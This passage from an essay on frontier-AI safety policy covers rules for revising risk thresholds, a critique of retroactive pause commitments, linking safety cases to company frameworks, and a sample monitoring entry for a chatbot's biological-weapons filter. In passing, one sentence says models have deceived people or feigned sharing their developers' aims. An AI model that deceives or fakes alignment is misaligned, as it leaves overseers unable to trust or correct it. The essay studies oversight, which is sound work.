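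One objection is that rules like these would freeze early mistakes. How serious this is depends on which mistakes are more common. If early thresholds are mostly too lax, the rules do almost no harm, because they don't restrict tightening. If the thresholds are mostly too strict, a bad one could hold back a harmless model for months. The outside body should therefore be able to apply new wording to an existing model, provided it publishes its reasons and the result under both the old and new wording. Correcting a mistake would then take a few weeks, which is short compared with the time it takes to train a frontier model.

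The rules might also discourage companies from writing precise thresholds, since a vague one never needs revising. It would help to let companies label a threshold provisional when they first publish it and set a date for review. A change made at that review would look much less suspicious than one made the week before a verdict.

### Retroactive commitments

Some people who worry about AI risk want companies to go further and adopt *retroactive if-then commitments*. A company would ask what it would have promised in, say, 2020 if it had thought about the question then, and act as though it had made that promise. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies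 have put them in place.

The proposal is right that people get used to alarming results when these arrive gradually, and asking what would have shocked them six years ago is one way to notice this. But the imagined promise is weak evidence, because its writer already knows what happened and can choose the conditions that models have met and leave out those they haven't. This is the same fault as picking the most reassuring of five tests, except that it makes models look more dangerous rather than safer. "Until researchers agree" is also a poor condition for lifting a pause, since they may never agree.

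Documents actually written at the time avoid the first problem. A reviewer could apply the companies' 2023 policies, or the British guidance from that year, word for word to a 2027 model. The result wouldn't bind anyone, but it would show how far the standards had moved.

### Letting safety cases and frameworks correct each other

Pistillo wants a failed safety case to force a change in the company's framework. The framework would commit the company to making a safety case at least before further development, before staff use the model and before release. If the case could not show convincingly that the risk was low, the company would strengthen the safeguards in its framework, and eventually it would also promise not to proceed until the case succeeded. Pistillo's sample wording applies when a model is "plausibly capable" of something on the list and the company can't demonstrate that it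 is safe, so an unclear result would be enough to trigger the response.

Pistillo would also replace broad thresholds with *precursory capabilities*, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. These are easier to test and appear earlier. But experts may not agree on the list, and an international standard typically takes about three years, which is a long time in AI. Pistillo suggests that companies start with the parts they agree on and let standards bodies build on them.

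The main objection to linking the documents, already raised against high-assurance safety cases, is that companies may fail to produce the cases and carry on anyway. Auditors might also approve weak cases under pressure, as Westover expects. Pistillo's answer is to first require companies to write cases and learn from them, then phase in the duty to stop as the cases improve. That is sensible, but it delays the only duty that would stop a dangerous model.

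Linking safety cases to the framework also creates a danger, because the company writes the safety cases and could use a successful one to loosen the framework. It could argue in a safety case that a threshold is unnecessary, then cite that argument to delete the threshold from the framework. A failed safety case should therefore strengthen the safeguards at once, while a successful one should only allow the company to propose a change under the five rules.

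### A specimen entry

The entry below covers one claim in the imagined chatbot's safety case and uses the 473-request test described earlier. Even a very good filter, one that misses one forbidden request in a thousand, has about a 40% chance of failing that test at least once in six months. The first response is therefore a restriction the company can tolerate, which it lifts if the filter passes a larger second test. A filter that still missed 1% of forbidden requests would pass the second test only about 1% of the time, while the very good filter would pass it 95% of the time. As before, the figures assume that the requests are independent and realistic.

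| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 March to 31 August 2027, the public chatbot's filter misses fewer than 1% of requests for help with biological weapons |
| Observation | In the first week of each month, an outside laboratory sends 473 new forbidden requests through the public service and counts the misses |
| Cut-off | Two or more misses; a test that the laboratory has not finished by the eighth of the month counts as a failure |
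| Error rate | A filter that misses 1% passes 5% of the time; one that misses 0.1% fails 8% of the time |
| Watcher | The laboratory, which sends each count to the company's safety officer and an outside reviewer at the same time |
| Who decides | The safety officer, who has no part in product launches, orders the action and cannot waive it |
| Action | Limit answers about laboratory biology to vetted users; if the restriction is still in force after 14 days, withdraw the chatbot |
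| Deadline | 24 hours after a failed test; if the safety officer has not acted by then, the restriction starts automatically |
| Who is told | The public, within seven days, with the count, the date and the action |
| What lifts the action | The laboratory sends 840 new requests to the repaired filter and finds no more than two misses |
| Revision rule | The company may tighten this entry at any time. It may loosen it only for a later model, after a public redline, 60 days' notice and the reviewer's approval, and must report results under this wording for another year |
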